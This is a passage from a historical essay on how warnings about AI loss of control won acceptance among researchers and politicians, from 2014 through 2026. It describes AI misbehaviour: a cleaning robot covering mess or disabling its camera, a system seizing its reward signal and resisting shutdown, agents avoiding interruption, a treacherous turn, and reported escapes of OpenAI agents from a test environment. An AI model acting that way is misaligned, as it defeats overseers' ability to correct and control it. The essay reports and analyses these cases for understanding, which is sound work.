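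Hawking made the article news, but his support was not quite independent. A notice from the University of Cambridge (2014) lists Hawking, Tegmark and Russell as advisory board members of the Cambridge centre, which their article named among the few places doing serious research. Tegmark had also just helped to found the Future of Life Institute, which the article also named. These ties don't make them insincere, but a reader who counted the four signatures, the two institutes and the book as seven separate judgements would have counted the same circle of people several times.

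The blogger Scott Alexander noticed that sceptics kept changing which endorsements they would accept. He wrote on Slate Star Codex that in 2007 people told him to come back when somebody other than internet crackpots believed in the danger. After Gates, Hawking and Musk voiced concern, the objection became that no real AI expert shared it. William Hamilton had challenged the phrenologists in a similar way, but this time advocates could meet the challenge. Alexander listed professors and senior industry scientists who had spoken of extreme risk or of machines soon overtaking people. One of them, David McAllester, had chaired the long-term control group on the 2009 AAAI panel, which had reassured the public. McAllester thought machines would eventually design better versions of themselves and called that scenario "incredibly dangerous". The list shows that some experts were worried, but not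 how common they were, because Alexander went looking for them. It also included people who weren't alarmed, such as Moravec, who still looked forward to humanity's replacement.

Researchers in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, could still dismiss Russell. The three best known, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, mostly played down the danger. In 2012 a deep network had won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, after most of the field had neglected the approach for years. Researchers who had stuck with it associated Russell, whose textbook was the standard one, with the methods they had just beaten. Some labelled his work "good old-fashioned AI", a nickname for programs built out of hand-written rules. The label was unfair to Russell, who worked on probability and learning, and it didn't answer his argument, which applies to any capable machine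 with the wrong objective. It is also harder to check the objective of a trained network than to read a list of rules.

The best-known reply came from Andrew Ng, a deep learning researcher who had also sat on the AAAI panel and was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots* in February 2015, he said he didn't work on keeping AI from becoming evil for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Mars might one day have too many people, some of them dying of pollution, he said, but nobody can do anything productive about it now. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quotes a shorter version he gave at a conference a year later: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars."

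Ng had a technical reason for thinking human-level AI was far off. Translation programs had by then been trained on nearly all the text that exists in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people. He concluded that people must learn by a very different method, which nobody had yet found. He thought human-level AI might take hundreds or thousands of years, and he worried more about AI's effect on jobs. When the interviewer asked about the next forty years, he did not really answer.

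The word "evil" made the concern sound sillier than it was, because Bostrom's paperclip machine is not malicious. But Ng's claim that nobody could usefully work on the problem yet was serious. Even if human-level AI was far off, that alone would not prove him right. To answer him, someone had to find a part of the problem that a researcher could work on in 2015.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute invited about 80 people to a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tallinn, the Cambridge centre and the institute funded and supported it. No journalists attended, and participants could not pass on what others had said without permission. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists mostly senior AI people as scientific organisers, including Russell, Norvig, three founders of DeepMind, and Horvitz and Selman, who had led the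 AAAI panel.

Bostrom, Vinge and Yudkowsky all came this time, unlike in 2009, but the organisers did not open with them. The first day was mainly on general overviews and the economy. Sunday morning was on how and when people might create human-level AI, and the organisers left until later the question of whether machines would have goals. The session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" did not start until late on Sunday afternoon, after two long breaks on the beach. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke, and then Yudkowsky and Vinge sat on a panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind and Murray Shanahan, a roboticist at Imperial College London.

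Privacy mattered because some researchers seem to have been more worried than they let on. Russell reported that senior people who had never shown public concern were telling him in private that the field should take the issue very seriously. Karnofsky heard from friends that their colleagues in machine learning were sometimes reluctant to discuss it for fear of looking unserious. If many people hold a view that each finds embarrassing, they can all stay quiet for years. A private meeting lets them learn, with little risk to their reputations, how many others hold it.

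The meeting produced an open letter. In the Future of Life Institute's review of the year, Conn (2015) claims that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety beforehand and that "essentially everyone" present had signed the letter by the end. Conn was writing for the organisers, and people who accept an invitation to such a meeting are already more open to the subject than most. Researchers were also changing their minds because machines were improving, as Selman had observed. Nobody surveyed the participants before and after, so the meeting's effect is uncertain.

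The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is mildly worded, though one passage comes almost word for word from the Hawking article. Both texts say that the potential benefits are huge, that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, and that nobody can predict what people will achieve when AI magnifies that intelligence. The article then warns that AI might be the last event in human history, whereas the letter recommends studying "how to reap its benefits while avoiding potential pitfalls". The letter also drops war from the article's hope of ending war, disease and poverty.

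The letter does not mention extinction, superintelligence or machines that escape control, whereas Turing had told people to expect machines to take control. Its central demand, that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", is hard to disagree with. A longer document attached to the letter lists research priorities, starting with economics, law and the reliability of existing software and covering the control of much more capable systems towards the end.

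This let almost anybody sign the letter. Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Horvitz, Selman, Musk, Hawking and Rees all did, as did Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard, who had mocked Yudkowsky's scenario of a galaxy of smiley faces. Close to 7,000 people had signed when the AAAI's magazine printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and the total later passed 11,000. Karnofsky, who was by then persuaded of the danger, did not consider the letter a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments, and he was right. LeCun's signature shows acceptance in the weak sense that he thought it respectable to study whether AI systems do what people want.

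### Grants, and a critic who became a funder

As the meeting ended, Musk announced a gift of $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research grants. The institute received nearly 300 applications and on 1 July 2015 named 37 winning teams, which shared about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy. By Sandberg's figures, about $1.8 million of that went to researchers at Bostrom's institute. Other recipients included people with no earlier link to the cause, such as the roboticist Manuela Veloso, and leading figures in the field, such as Thomas Dietterich, the president of the AAAI.

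A professor who did not fear superintelligence could still apply if some of her existing work fit the call, such as research on detecting when a program faces a situation it cannot handle. The grants were therefore a good way to recruit competent people, but the number of applications is a poor guide to how many applicants believed in the danger.

Karnofsky's change of mind is the best documented of the period, because he had published his objections in detail before he dropped them. He first heard the argument in 2007 and thought the basic logic reasonable. Writing for GiveWell in 2010, he regretted that many people laughed off the enormous risks of AI, but he did not think the Singularity Institute was a good place to give money. He explained why at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in May 2012.

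He criticised the organisation for its "lack of impressive endorsements" and for losing $118,803 to theft in 2009, out of a budget of about $541,000. He also objected to its argument. He thought that even if the institute built what it believed to be a Friendly superintelligence, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people checked the design, the chance of a disaster would exceed 90 percent, a bleaker view than the institute's own. He proposed not building machines that act on goals at all. Google Maps, for example, works out a good route and displays it, but you do the driving, and it has no reason to trick you. He called such software a "tool", as opposed to an "agent" that carries out its own plans, and thought very advanced AI could work in the same way. He also suspected that the future would differ so much from the institute's scenario that its theory of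 Friendliness would be irrelevant.

Karnofsky had reasoned that if the danger were real, the relevant scientists would say so. Since they didn't, he thought they probably had strong counterarguments that they had not bothered to publish, and he guessed that his point about tools was one of them. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he began to meet people who worked in AI, and he found that their colleagues were mostly uninterested and often had no particular reason for dismissing the risk. When *Superintelligence* appeared, he saw no AI researcher use the tool argument against it. Reports from Puerto Rico persuaded him that the unpublished counterarguments did not exist. No existing field was responsible for assessing the danger.

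The technology also weakened his case for tools. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things and receives a numerical reward for doing well, and it seemed this might make agents much easier to build than tools. Deep networks were also hard to inspect, so nobody could count on having software that showed its reasoning.

Experts' silence is evidence against a claim only if they have examined it, and Karnofsky checked whether they had. His new position still relied partly on other people's reactions. After first trusting the experts' silence, he came to trust the lack of a good reply, but critics who found the subject too silly to discuss would not have replied. Even so, because he checked for expert scrutiny and read the technical arguments himself, his reversal is better evidence than most endorsements of the time.

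Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority in 2016. That year, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI able to change the world as much as the industrial revolution had would be developed within 20 years. He did not think a catastrophic accident very likely, since he expected people to take precautions. He also believed that efforts to publicise the danger had already led to some inaccurate press coverage, which might provoke bad regulation. But he had a lot of money to direct. Open Philanthropy paid for most of Russell's new Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, and gave the Oxford institute £1.6 million in 2017. By then Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, a research company he had helped to found.

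### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the most direct answer yet to Ng. Two of them, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had been in Puerto Rico. The six wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour nobody intended, and argued that talk of superintelligence was unnecessary and tended to make discussion vague. Their running example was an office cleaning robot.

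The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it, and nobody told it that vases matter. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might cover the mess up or switch off its own camera. Its owner can't check every decision, so it has to learn from a few checks to throw out sweet wrappers but keep lost phones. It should be able to try out new ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. What it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory. For each problem, the paper proposed experiments that people could run on the systems of the day.

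Several of them are small versions of the original concern. A robot that turns off its camera to stop seeing dirt has found what Wiener called a "colorful imitation" of its purpose. Karnofsky described how the same fault could grow in a sufficiently capable learning system. The system could take control of its own reward signal, set it to the maximum, and then avoid being shut down so that nobody could set it back, which would be a mathematically correct solution to the task.

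Resistance to correction got similar treatment. In 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Oxford institute presented a paper on "safely interruptible agents" at a mainstream AI conference. Suppose a robot can sort boxes indoors or earn more reward by fetching boxes from outside, but whenever it rains, someone switches it off and carries it in. The robot loses reward each time, so it may learn to stay indoors, although its owner wanted only to keep it dry. Orseau and Armstrong showed that this depends on the learning method. Some methods estimate the value of an action by assuming that the robot will make the best choices afterwards, so under the right conditions the interruptions do not distort what it learns in the long run. Other methods use what actually happened afterwards, and need a small change. The result covers only simple learners, and is little guide to how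 a machine would behave if it understood what an off switch is and made plans around it. But it was a theorem, so any specialist could check it without holding a view about human extinction.

Once the concern had been translated into ordinary research problems, a computer scientist could spend a career doing excellent work on how to keep a cleaning robot from breaking vases or putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, and never consider whether people might one day lose control of a machine. The growth in "AI safety" papers after 2016 is therefore weak evidence that more researchers believed in loss of control.

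### What researchers had accepted by 2017

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held its next big AI meeting at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years before. The resulting principles, which many leading AI researchers signed, were bolder than the 2015 letter. They called for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks" and for strict controls on systems that improve themselves. That year the Oxford institute also started a programme on how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. A graduate student could now tell a supervisor that she wanted to work on AI safety and probably not be dismissed.

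Researchers were often polite about the subject but not interested in it. Most treated it as one speciality among many. Plenty said in surveys that AI might one day surpass people, but even they seldom changed what they worked on. Karnofsky observed in 2016 that the organisations devoted to the risk still had few people with experience in mainstream AI research, and that researchers in the field had few incentives to get involved. Most of the money for work on the risk came from a few rich donors.

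Governments had barely begun to take up the concern. Bostrom spoke at a United Nations event in October 2015, and British members of parliament came to hear him and Russell in London, but no law or regulation followed. In October 2016, a White House committee on technology concluded in a report on the future of AI that long-term concerns about superintelligent machines should have little impact on current policy.

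## Why did leading AI scientists and then politicians take it up after 2022?

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. For most of their careers, all three thought machines more capable than people were too far off to worry about. In the spring of 2023 Hinton and Bengio said publicly that they had changed their minds, while LeCun, who had seen the same research and new systems, still held his earlier view.

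### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

Hinton had expected machines to overtake people eventually, but he thought it was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. He worried about people using AI to do things like build autonomous weapons or spread fake news. He told The Spectator Australia that he had "always kind of ignored" the threat to humanity's existence. Then Google built PaLM, a language model that shocked him because it could explain why a joke was funny.

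He had also long believed that computer models were weaker than brains. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports a May 2023 talk in which he explained why he had changed his mind. Models like GPT-4 have far fewer connections than a brain, but he thought they knew a thousand times as much as any person. Many copies of a model can run at once and immediately share what each one learns, whereas a physicist has to teach quantum mechanics to each student slowly and painfully.

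The rest of Hinton's argument was the familiar idea of instrumental convergence, that a machine able to set its own subgoals would soon seek more control.

In December 2024, when Hinton was in Stockholm to collect the Nobel Prize in Physics, an interviewer asked what he would have done differently. He said he wished he had worried about the existential threat from AI sooner (*Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*). He recalled that Turing had raised it in about one sentence, and said most people don't think about it "until it gets close". By then he saw a 50 percent chance that machines would become smarter than people within roughly 4 to 19 years. He did not claim to know what would happen next, and he called people "crazy" if they were sure that AI would be safe or that it would take over.

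Bengio knew the argument years before it moved him. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book, *Human Compatible*. He understood the case intellectually and thought it good that some people worked on safety, but he continued his own research. Human-level AI seemed "decades to centuries away", and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened. He also assumed that such AI would work quite differently from existing methods, so nobody could design safeguards for it yet. Andrew Ng had reasoned similarly when he compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars.

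When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured, because the best systems had more or less mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and was visibly better at deliberate reasoning. Bengio had argued in his papers that this would need new ingredients, but as far as he could tell the improvement came mostly from more computing power, longer training and more data. He was also two years into his own project that might close the remaining gap. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence.

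Only then did he read more about AI safety, and he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

Bengio also gives a less flattering explanation for the delay. He writes that he had been "looking the other way" because it is painful to think that your life's work may be destructive and comforting to find reasons why it isn't. He told TIME that the change was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb. In another essay, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he says he would really like to be convinced that there is no need to worry.

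Bengio says his views shifted gradually. People often remember their changes of mind as neater than they were, but his account can be checked against the public record. In early May 2023, AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* still listed him with LeCun as not quite agreeing with Hinton. By the end of the month, he had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

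### Why LeCun was not persuaded

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made three main arguments. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that being intelligent does not make something want to dominate. They argued that people have that wish because of evolution, and that a machine that never evolved has no reason to share it. After ChatGPT appeared, LeCun argued that language models have a poor grasp of the physical world and cannot really plan, so human-level machines will need another design. He expects engineers to build limits into that design and improve them through experience, much as they made jet engines reliable.

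*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, treats Yann LeCun's estimate of the danger as effectively zero. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper by economists, lists him beside a scenario called "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI", with a risk below 0.01 percent.

His point about domination does not answer the argument from instrumental convergence, which does not assume that AI inherits an urge to dominate. The argument about language models is like the one Bengio gave up after GPT-4, and later progress has weakened it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. In 2023, researchers had expected that kind of achievement to take 27 years.

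The argument about engineering is stronger, because engineering has made almost every dangerous technology safer. But it assumes that engineers will get the behaviour they designed and survive the early failures. Hinton doubts they will get that behaviour, because people program only the learning procedure and the network then finds its own structure in the data. They also might not survive an early failure if a machine behaves well until it is too strong to correct, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn.

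### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signers agreed that reducing the danger of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like reducing the dangers of pandemics and nuclear war.

David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested keeping the statement to a single sentence so that more people could agree to it. The Future of Life Institute's letter in March had asked for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. More than 27,000 people signed it, including Bengio, but anyone who thought a pause was unworkable had a reason not to. Hinton thought it was naive to expect companies and countries to stop, and he signed only the statement.

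More than 100 professors of AI signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but LeCun did not. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, whose AAAI panel had been reassuring in 2009, also signed. So did Ray Kurzweil, who had told Bill Joy 23 years earlier that guidelines and oversight would be enough.

Signing the statement committed nobody to anything, because it includes no rule, budget or deadline. A company head could sign it and continue training larger models. Critics such as the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru pointed out that some of the people giving the warning had invested billions of dollars in AI companies.

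The statement also leaves out how AI would cause extinction. A signer might have been thinking of a terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a virus, which is misuse rather than loss of control. So the signatures show that leading scientists and executives were willing to warn publicly of extinction from AI, but not how many of them expected machines to resist correction. The organisers wanted only to make it easier to speak about extreme risks. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, replied that his government was looking at the matter "very carefully", and in November he hosted the meeting at Bletchley Park where governments signed their declaration on AI risks.

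### Did the field change its mind?

Surveys are the best way to find out whether ordinary AI researchers' views changed along with those of their famous colleagues. AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, asked authors at leading AI conferences nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) summarises the 2016 results, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares those from 2022 and 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers a 2019 survey by a different team, which changed many of the questions.

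In the surveys, high-level machine intelligence means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. To answer the "extremely bad" question, respondents must assume that such machines will exist and judge their long-run effect on humanity.

| Year | Replies and response rate | Outcome in the question | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | "Extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | 5% |
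| 2019 | 524 (20%), with 296 used in the forecasts | "Extremely bad", with machine intelligence defined differently | 2% |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | "Extremely bad" | 5% |
| 2022 | 149 of the 738 | AI advances cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% |
| 2022 | 162 of the 738 | Human inability to control AI causes the same | 10% |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | "Extremely bad" | 5% |
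| 2023 | 1,321 of the 2,778 | AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% |
| 2023 | 661 of the 2,778 | Human inability to control AI causes the same | 10% |
| 2023 | 655 of the 2,778 | AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 5% |

In the AI Impacts surveys, the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome did not change between 2022 and 2023. The 2022 survey took place a few months before ChatGPT's release, and the next one in the autumn of 2023, after GPT-4, Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement. The average probability fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of respondents who gave such an outcome at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent. Over the same period, the forecast date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047, after moving only one year between 2016 and 2022.

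Researchers therefore learned, as Hinton and Bengio had, that advanced AI was coming sooner, but they didn't raise their estimate of the danger. The survey question was how badly things would go if such machines existed, so someone could answer 5 percent whether they expected them in 2047 or 2147. Hinton mostly changed his mind about when he needed to worry, which the surveys measured poorly.

In 2016, the year Ng repeated his joke about Mars, the typical researcher already gave a 5 percent chance of something like extinction. When the profession's leaders spoke publicly about the risk in 2023, many of its members had been acknowledging it in surveys for years.

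The share of respondents who wanted society to give safety research more priority did grow, from 48 percent in 2016 to 70 percent in 2023. Most of that rise had happened by the 2022 survey, before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT did not cause it. The timing fits better with researchers' work in those years to turn safety into ordinary technical problems. Respondents in 2023 were still not very worried in practice. A majority called Russell's problem of machines that do what you ask for and not what you want "very important" or one of the most important in the field, but they generally did not think it more valuable to work on than other problems. And 55 percent thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

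Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covers criticism of the 2023 results. One obvious reason to doubt the 5 percent figure is that worried people may have been keener to reply. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress. People who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, so activists probably didn't produce the result. But this also means that many of the answers were guesses by people who had barely considered the question.

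The answers are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet the group asked about loss of control gave a median of 10 percent, while the group asked about AI overall gave 5 percent. Grace and colleagues cite another study with an even larger effect, in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of almost a million depending on the format of the question. The surveys are good evidence that few AI researchers consider the danger absurd, but they don't reliably measure how large it is.

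Newer evidence is thin. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but has not published the results, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still uses the 2023 figures as its benchmark for human opinion. A 2025 survey from University College London had about 50 percent more respondents than the 2023 survey, but only 4 percent of the people contacted replied. It asked an open question about what worried respondents, and 3 percent brought up existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). A researcher could easily give extinction a 5 percent chance when asked but never raise the subject otherwise.

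*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers from universities, AI companies and nonprofits. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could repeatedly improve themselves, and 17 transcripts included the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Most of the researchers no longer found Good's idea outlandish, though the AAAI panel had been sceptical of it overall in 2009. But 25 people are too few to show what the whole field thinks, and 11 of them worked or had worked at the companies with the most advanced systems.

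### Letters and resignations, 2025 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 demanded much more than the one-sentence statement of 2023. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed again, as did an unusual mix of public figures, including the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had all signed the 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction a priority, did not sign this call for a ban, which would have stopped their own work.

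In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. According to Lichtenberg, the letter followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed testing environment. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* dates the escape of OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face to August, after the letter, so either there were two escapes or one of the dates is wrong.

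Pachocki went further in a 6 September essay quoted by Axios, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In seven posts, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded moderate in the press admitted their fear in private. He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had, but believed they had to build superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.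 He was hopeful about agreements between American companies and thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary.

The next day, TIME published Booth's interview with Coxon, *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*), and then published a plan to keep building.

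Lichtenberg compares the reach of Coxon's post with that of two earlier resignations, but his figures need checking because Fortune used generative AI as a research tool for the article. He reports that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views by 10 September. The Chinese technology writer 小小 (2026) put the count above 150 million a day later in *拿所有人的命在赌！一条离职贴被刷1.5亿次，炮轰OpenAI和Anthropic铤而走险*, and paddo reported 169 million on 13 September. These increases are plausible for a post that was still spreading. paddo also says Coxon's post had 28 times as many views as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024. That ratio is consistent with Lichtenberg's figure of 6.1 million for Leike, although both writers may have used the same source.

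Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and Lichtenberg gives his post roughly 1 million views. This third figure is weaker because it covers only the first 48 hours and has no second source. Lichtenberg also mistakenly turns Coxon's views into "over 100 million accounts", though one person can view a post several times. Even so, Coxon reached a far larger audience than Leike, who had been a much more senior safety researcher and had made a similar complaint.

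### From the post to Congress

Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" model development.

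The Trump administration did not agree. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". The companies' own record was mixed. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

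By early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI, which the newsletter Transformer reviewed in "The strongest AI bills yet". Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is looser, with no binding federal safety standards. A draft called the SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the concern about losing control of AI. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm others in ways nobody intended, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Congress had accepted the subject by then but hadn't agreed on what to do, since none of the three had become law and only the SAFE AI Act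 had a Republican backer.

### Explanations for the timing

The arrival of more capable systems is the explanation that best fits when the scientists spoke out. Hinton cited PaLM, and Bengio cited ChatGPT and GPT-4, all of which appeared within about a year of their public warnings. The timing was similar in 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out five days before Coxon's post and OpenAI announced its Millennium Prize proof on the day he resigned. But LeCun saw the same systems as Hinton and Bengio and was not alarmed, and the typical survey respondent began to expect advanced AI much sooner without becoming more worried about it. Better systems seem to have alarmed mainly people who already found the argument for concern plausible but had been counting on having plenty of time.

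New arguments had much less influence. Bengio had seen Russell's case in 2019 and set it aside. In 2023 he accepted the same case but expected the danger sooner. Hinton's point about copies that share what they learn was new to him, but Bostrom had listed it among the advantages of digital minds in 2014. The older work still mattered because, once both men started looking for an explanation of what might go wrong, it gave them a worked-out one.

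Leaving Google made Hinton's warning blunter and more newsworthy, but it can't explain why so many people who kept their jobs spoke up as well. Hinton gave freedom to speak as one reason for leaving. He told WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* that he wanted to "blow the whistle", and he said he hadn't wanted to criticise companies publicly while he worked for one. But he also gave his age, 75, as a reason, and Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* records that he had called extinction "not inconceivable" in March 2023, while still at Google. Bengio was a university professor and had no such job to leave. Amodei signed the 2023 statement while running an AI company, and the 1,100 employees who spoke up in July 2026 still had their jobs.

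A cascade, in which people follow the visible beliefs of others, explains some of what happened in 2023. Within three months there was an open letter, Hinton's departure from Google, and a statement meant to make it easier for others to admit concern. Many researchers had already told surveys they saw some risk, so these events probably changed what people would say in public more than what they thought. Hinton and Bengio fit this pattern poorly. They describe particular systems and reasons, and Hinton had spent decades on neural networks while most of the field considered them hopeless. But their rank did help others to follow. Hinton expected his Nobel Prize to make people "take me more seriously" about AI risk, as University of Toronto Mississauga's *As his public stature grows* reports, though the prize was for physics and added nothing to the evidence.

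The cascade explanation is stronger for September 2026, when a junior researcher's post with a familiar message drew 28 times the audience of a senior researcher's. But it explains the size of the reaction better than its timing, because it doesn't show why this post spread when Sharma's, seven months earlier, had not.

Lichtenberg's proposed explanation is public anger over data centres, the buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI. This doesn't account for 2023, when hardly anybody was protesting about them. Several pollsters found that American opinion shifted in February and March 2026, from an even three-way split to majority opposition. By September, 64 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity rates. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects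 worth about $130 billion in the first three months of the year. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to restrict it.

Those voters were mostly angry about electricity bills and their neighbourhoods, and none of these polls shows that they feared losing control of a machine. But their anger made it safer for American politicians to criticise AI companies on any subject. Sharma's post came just as opinion was turning and Coxon's came after, which fits this explanation. Coxon's also came after the Hugging Face break-in and in the same week as the most impressive AI results so far, so it is impossible to tell from the dates how much was due to the anger and how much to the technology. That British politicians responded just as quickly is weak evidence for the technology's influence, since American electricity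 bills did not affect their voters.

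## How did warnings about other technologies win acceptance, or fail to?

By the longest count, 72 years passed between the first warning that people might lose control of AI and its endorsement by leading AI scientists. Whether that is slow depends on how long other warnings took. Useful comparisons are the warnings about five other subjects: nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA, asteroid impacts, mirror bacteria and molecular nanotechnology. Asteroids are not a technology, but the people who warned about them also had difficulty getting experts to take seriously a catastrophe that nobody alive had seen.

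### Nuclear weapons

Leo Szilárd worried about the neutron chain reaction from the time he thought of it, in London in September 1933. If an element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed, the number of reactions could double at every step, and a large enough lump would release an enormous amount of energy. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* quotes his warning that someone might build explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs".

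Britain's leading physicists thought the reaction would not work, suspected Szilárd of wanting to make money from the patent, and considered secrecy alien to science. Their doubts about the physics were justified, because nobody in 1934 knew of an element that behaved as the patent required. Szilárd wanted to start his search with iridium, which is a long way from uranium in the periodic table. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian calls Szilárd "half-crank and half-visionary" and sees no good reason why anyone at the time should have thought his idea workable. Szilárd predicted in 1935 that many people would find action "premature" until it was too late to act.

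In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found the missing element when they discovered that neutrons could split uranium. Until then, only two people had thought of a neutron chain reaction, according to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it within about a week of the news.

Physicists did not all agree that fission was dangerous. When Szilárd asked Fermi to keep research on it secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilárd thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

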